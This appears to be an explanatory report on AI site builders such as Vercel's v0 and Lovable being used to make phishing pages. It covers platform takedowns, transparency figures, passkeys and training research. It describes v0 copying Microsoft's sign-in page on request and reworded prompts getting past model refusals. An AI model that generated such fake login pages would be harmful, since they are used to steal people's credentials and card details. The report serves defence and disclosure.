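AI's share of all phishing is harder to measure, because the usual totals don't show how the pages were made. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry body that pools reports from its members and the public, uses the number of unique phishing sites, identified by their addresses, as a main measure in its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026). Dividing Gen's or Proofpoint's count by such a total would mix figures from organizations with different customers and different rules for what counts as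 one site.

A count limited to AI site builders would also miss phishers who use a general chatbot and host the result elsewhere. Google alleges that the Outsider operation did something like this with Gemini, and eWeek's *Google Lawsuit* (2026) links the operation to thousands of fake websites. If Gemini writes one template for a phishing kit and a thousand customers put it online, that could count as a thousand AI-made pages or as one page with a thousand copies. To make a fair estimate, researchers would have to decide which way to count, then take a random sample of phishing pages from every kind of host and check how each was made.

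## What did Vercel do, and what protects users?

By the time Okta published its findings on 1 July 2025, Vercel had blocked access to the phishing sites Okta identified. Neither company has said how long the sites were online, or whether Vercel also closed the accounts behind them.

The two companies also worked on ways for outsiders to report abuse. Bordjiba and De la Hoz described this work in the past tense, but Axios reported that it was still under way and was specific to v0. Ty Sbano, Vercel's security chief, told Axios that misuse was "an industry-wide challenge" and that Vercel was "investing in systems and partnerships to catch abuse quickly". In that statement, he did not describe those systems or promise that v0 would refuse requests like the one in Okta's video.

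### Does v0 now refuse to copy login pages?

v0 did not refuse in May 2026, when DeHarty got it to produce a copy of Microsoft's sign-in page without opening an account. One success is little evidence of how often v0 refuses. But Vercel has not announced a block on copying login pages or published a refusal rate, and no one else has published a systematic test of v0.

Vercel's *Acceptable Use Policy* bans fraud, impersonation and phishing on all its services, and Vercel can cut off a user immediately if it reasonably believes they have broken the policy. Users of its AI tools also may not bypass safety measures or remove metadata that identifies content as AI-generated. Deleting a tag like the one that linked v0 to the fake Malwarebytes site would therefore break the rules too, but that is unlikely to deter someone already committing fraud.

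A separate AI policy from Vercel (2026), in force since 31 March, covers v0 by name. It refers to "certain safeguards to prevent and report misuse or abuse" but does not describe them or mention login pages.

Vercel checks v0 projects before they go online, but the checks it has described look for security flaws rather than phishing. Vercel's *When code is written by AI, secure defaults must be the foundation* reports that v0 blocked more than 17,000 deployments in one month, mostly because they would have exposed API keys (the passwords that programs use with each other) or had similar flaws. A competently built phishing page could pass all of these checks. But Vercel can already inspect a v0 project automatically and stop it from going live, so it would not have to start from scratch to screen for fake login pages. It may already screen for them without disclosing how, since the details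 would help phishers.

### How much phishing Vercel removes

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish figures on content moderation at least once a year, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under DSA bring enhanced clarity*. Vercel's transparency report shows that it acted on 14,958 reports, of which 8,460 (57%) were about phishing. Vercel detected 46% of the phishing cases itself and learned of the rest from outsiders.

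It counted cryptocurrency phishing separately and did much worse there, detecting only 18 of 284 cases itself. The fake cryptocurrency sites that Okta found on Vercel would presumably belong in that group.

The figures are probably older than Okta's case. Vercel did not date them, but it described automatic notices to users as something it was introducing in 2024. It does not appear to have published a newer edition, and it did not count v0 separately.

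The 46% leaves out phishing sites that nobody noticed, so it does not measure the share of all phishing sites that Vercel caught. The report also has no figure for how quickly Vercel acted. Vercel said it could not give median times by country because it did not collect the locations of the people reporting, but an overall median would not have required locations.

Vercel recorded a "service suspension" in 4,443 of the phishing cases, an "account restriction" in 3,606 and a "visibility restriction" in 411. It did not define these terms. If a suspension took down the site but left the account usable, the account holder could immediately publish another page in more than half of the cases.

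### Reports that stayed open

Some posts on Vercel's community forum describe long waits. Each is one person's account, and people whose reports Vercel handled promptly had no reason to post, so the posts are not good evidence of how long removal usually took.

At the end of June 2025, a forum poster writing for a company's security team complained that six abuse reports were still pending, the oldest from 30 May (dbabbitt-6465, 2025). The forum's automatic reply suggested a guide to domain problems and mentioned that v0 could help narrow down the cause. The poster later wrote that six of the eight reported phishing pages were still online. On 7 July, six days after Okta's announcement, a Vercel employee apologized for the delay and said the Vercel team was working on the reports.

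During the Africa Cup of Nations (December 2025 to January 2026), the security company Group-IB posted about a fake ticket shop it had found, which collected visitors' card details. Group-IB was acting for the African and Moroccan football federations, and said it had already used Vercel's abuse form and received no response. The shop's vercel.app address began with "v0-", which may mean that v0 made it, although anyone can choose a name like that.

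In an undated post, Harm from the hosting company Cloud86 described a fake Cloud86 login page that stayed online after several reports. Some customers had told the company they mistook it for the real one.

Weeks are a long time for a phishing page to survive. Tycoon2FA's customers, who paid for their hosting, often used addresses that lasted only one to three days. Cloudflare, which runs a competing hosting service, says it deals with reports of phishing that it hosts in under an hour. Fast removal evidently does not drive phishers away, because Cloudflare Pages still had the largest share of links in Kaspersky's count of cloud-hosted phishing.

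### Where a platform can step in

An AI site builder can try to stop a phishing page when someone asks for it, when they publish it, or after someone reports it. Lovable has acted at all three points. The company told Proofpoint that in July 2025 it began checking prompts as users type them and scanning published projects daily. It also took down hundreds of phishing domains in the same week that Proofpoint reported its findings. Lovable's staff had already found some of those domains. The company planned further checks on user accounts for that autumn.

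Later in 2025, Lovable added a scanner from Guardio, the company whose benchmark had given Lovable the worst score in April. The scanner checks new Lovable sites for phishing, scams and "bridge pages", which look harmless but lead visitors to something malicious. Guardio described this as detection "at creation", and CTech's *Vibe coding unicorn Lovable and Israel's Guardio partner* reported that it let Lovable block sites before publication. But Lovable's head of security, Igor Andriushchenko, said the scan happens as a site is published. If so, the scan does not stop anyone from generating a phishing page and using its code elsewhere.

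There is no public independent test of whether these measures work. Guardio said that Lovable was preventing millions of harmful visits, but did not explain how it calculated that number or say how many phishing sites the scanner missed. Guardio had earlier been one of Lovable's most useful critics. Its *Scamlexity* describes how, after the April benchmark, the company built a convincing fake Walmart shop on Lovable with one prompt. Guardio now supplies Lovable's scanner, so a better score from Guardio would be much weaker evidence of improvement.

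The evidence that the measures failed is also weak. SC Media's *Illicit activity powered by Lovable website builder abuse on the rise* reported that abuse had grown despite the new protections. But the campaigns it described came from Proofpoint's report, whose examples date from February to July 2025, so most of them predate the protections. Trend Micro saw a new spike in fake captcha pages in August, but it was tracking Lovable, Vercel and Netlify together.

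A useful test would send a builder requests for both phishing pages and ordinary login pages, then record how many of each it blocked and how long any published fakes stayed online. Counting only the blocked phishing pages would give a high score to a builder that blocked every login page. Nearly every application with user accounts needs a login page, and even a request to copy a famous one may come from that company's own designer or from someone preparing a training exercise. It is often impossible to tell from the wording of a request who sent it. Refusals by the underlying language models also leave gaps, as *PhishGen* found that reworded requests could still produce phishing pages.

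A check at publication can use more information because the page is finished. A scanner can check whose logo is on the page, where the form sends its data and whether the web address belongs to the company shown. For a fake Microsoft login page, this should usually be enough to justify holding the site for review. The check works less well for a page containing only a puzzle and a link, like those in the Tycoon campaigns on Lovable, because the fake login is on another company's server.

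Removal after a report is the most accurate of these measures because a person can check the page, but victims may have seen it by then. DeHarty also pointed out that nothing stops an attacker from building a replacement. v0 gives different output each time, so the replacement may share little code with the removed page. None of Vercel's checks apply to the open copies of v0 on GitHub.

### Why a perfect copy fails against a passkey

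Bordjiba and De la Hoz argued that the only reliable defence is to tie the user's sign-in method cryptographically to the real site, which security specialists call phishing-resistant authentication. The US standards agency NIST defines it as preventing a fake site from obtaining usable sign-in secrets "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", meaning the person signing in.

Passkeys are the most familiar example. Suppose an employee registers one at login.okta.com. Their phone or laptop creates two mathematically linked keys, sends the public key to Okta and keeps the private key. It also stores the domain with the private key.

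To sign the employee in, Okta sends a random number called a challenge. The employee unlocks the passkey with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, and the device uses the private key to sign the challenge together with information about the site. Okta checks the signature with the public key. The device does not send Okta the private key, and the employee types no secret into the sign-in page.

Now suppose the employee follows a link to a perfect copy of the page at a vercel.app address:

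1. The fake page asks the browser for a passkey.
2. The browser checks the domain it is actually connected to. The logo and text on the page make no difference.
3. The fake page can ask for the login.okta.com passkey by name, but the browser refuses because a vercel.app site has no right to use it.
4. If the fake page asks for a passkey for its own address instead, the device has none to offer.

Relaying the sign-in does not help the attacker. An adversary-in-the-middle page can pass a genuine challenge from Okta to the employee's browser, but the browser will not use the login.okta.com passkey on a vercel.app page. Even if the employee created a new passkey for the fake site, Okta would reject its signature, which would not match the public key on file.

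A code from a text message or an app has no such protection, so NIST does not count any method that relies on typing in a code as phishing-resistant. The fake page's appearance therefore matters a great deal when the employee has to decide where to type a code, but it hardly matters when the browser checks the domain.

### Is it the "only reliable defence"?

Okta sells a product of this kind, FastPass. In comments on a draft of NIST's guidelines, Okta called the clear definition of phishing-resistant authentication the draft's most consequential revision. It also welcomed the inclusion of methods that rely on the site's name, saying this would free companies to offer new products.

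But advice from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, supports the technical argument, and CISA has no such product to sell. Its *Implementing Phishing-Resistant MFA* (2022) called phishing-resistant MFA "the gold standard" and named FIDO/WebAuthn, the standards behind passkeys, as its only widely available form. In a separate post, CISA (2022) wrote that when an employee with this protection falls for a phishing email, "the attack will still fail". CISA kept this recommendation in an advisory it updated in July 2025, according to Biometric Update's *FIDO gets an apology and endorsement for Spider infestation prevention reiterated*.

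CISA was less absolute than Okta, writing that any MFA is better than none. For smaller businesses that could not yet adopt phishing-resistant methods, it recommended app-based codes or number matching (typing a number from the login screen into a phone app). It also listed smart cards as phishing-resistant. So Okta was right that phishing-resistant MFA defeats a fake login page, but FastPass is only one form of it, and weaker MFA still stops an attacker who has only a password.

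Besides phishing-resistant sign-in, Okta's Bordjiba and De la Hoz recommended that companies limit sensitive applications to registered or managed devices and ask for further proof of identity when a sign-in looks unusual. The device rule can stop an attacker even after a phishing page has collected a working password.

### What passkeys leave exposed

Many services let people sign in another way if their passkey is unavailable. NHI Management Group warned that if a service still accepts text-message codes, email codes or recovery codes, it can be only as secure as the weakest of them. A phishing page can collect the password and code instead. This is why Okta told customers to disable older methods as well as add new ones.

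Companies also need a procedure for employees who lose their phones. An attacker who calls the help desk and persuades staff to register a new device does not need the old passkey. The extortionists Mandiant described registered their own devices after stealing credentials, so companies need to protect device registration as carefully as sign-in.

Passkeys that sync between devices avoid some of these lost-phone problems, but syncing adds a risk because it copies their private keys from one device to another. NIST therefore treats these keys as exportable and does not allow them at its highest level of assurance, which requires keys that cannot leave the hardware.

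A passkey also protects only the sign-in itself, so malware on the employee's computer can still steal the session cookie afterwards. Device-code phishing gets around the domain check because the victim signs in at Microsoft's real site, where the passkey works normally. A passkey also doesn't stop anyone from typing a card number into a fake shop or parcel-delivery page, such as the fake UPS site built with Lovable.

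Passkeys take time to adopt. CISA noted that some systems do not support phishing-resistant MFA, that enrolling all staff at once may be impractical, and that users may resist the change. CISA suggested starting with services that already support this kind of MFA, including most hosted email and single sign-on, and with groups such as help-desk staff and system administrators. For a company that uses Okta, protecting the single sign-on account would secure the login that gives a thief the most access.

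### Does training still help?

Okta and Cofense both accept that a fake page may look right, but they differ on how much a company should depend on its employees noticing other warning signs. Bordjiba and De la Hoz of Okta wrote that organisations can no longer rely on teaching people to spot imperfect copies, though they still recommended updating awareness training to cover AI-generated threats. DeHarty of Cofense called training "key", but warned that telling people to look for obvious mistakes was no longer enough.

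The best recent evidence favours Okta's position. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees at UC San Diego Health in an eight-month randomized trial. They concluded that the training offered "limited value". Employees who had recently completed the annual security course were not significantly less likely to fall for the emails.

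The trial also tested embedded training, which appears immediately after someone falls for a simulated attack. It reduced the failure rate by only 1.7 percentage points, according to heise online's *Improvement of only 1.7 percent*. HR Dive reported that about 75% of people spent a minute or less on the material and a third closed the page without engaging with it.

People who completed interactive lessons did better, according to the University of Chicago's *New study reveals gaps in common types of cybersecurity training*. But employees who finish a lesson may already be more careful than those who close it, so the lessons may not be the cause. Mandatory training might reduce this problem. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) studied a continuous, compulsory programme and reached a more favourable conclusion. It was partly a response to an earlier study, run from July 2019 to October 2020,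 in which voluntary embedded training did not help and sometimes made employees more susceptible to phishing.

None of these studies tested whether people can tell a v0 page from a real one, but they do suggest that a company should not rely on busy employees to notice fake pages to protect its main accounts. Where passkeys are unavailable, a password manager offers some help because it normally fills in a password only on the domain where the user saved it. Users can still copy the password across themselves, so it is worth teaching them to stop if the login box stays empty.

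Training is more clearly useful against attacks that checking the domain can't catch. Employees can learn never to enter a device code someone else sent them, and to call the help desk back on a known number if a caller asks for an MFA code. They can also learn to report a suspicious page immediately, which gives the security team a chance to block it for colleagues while the host is still reviewing the abuse report.
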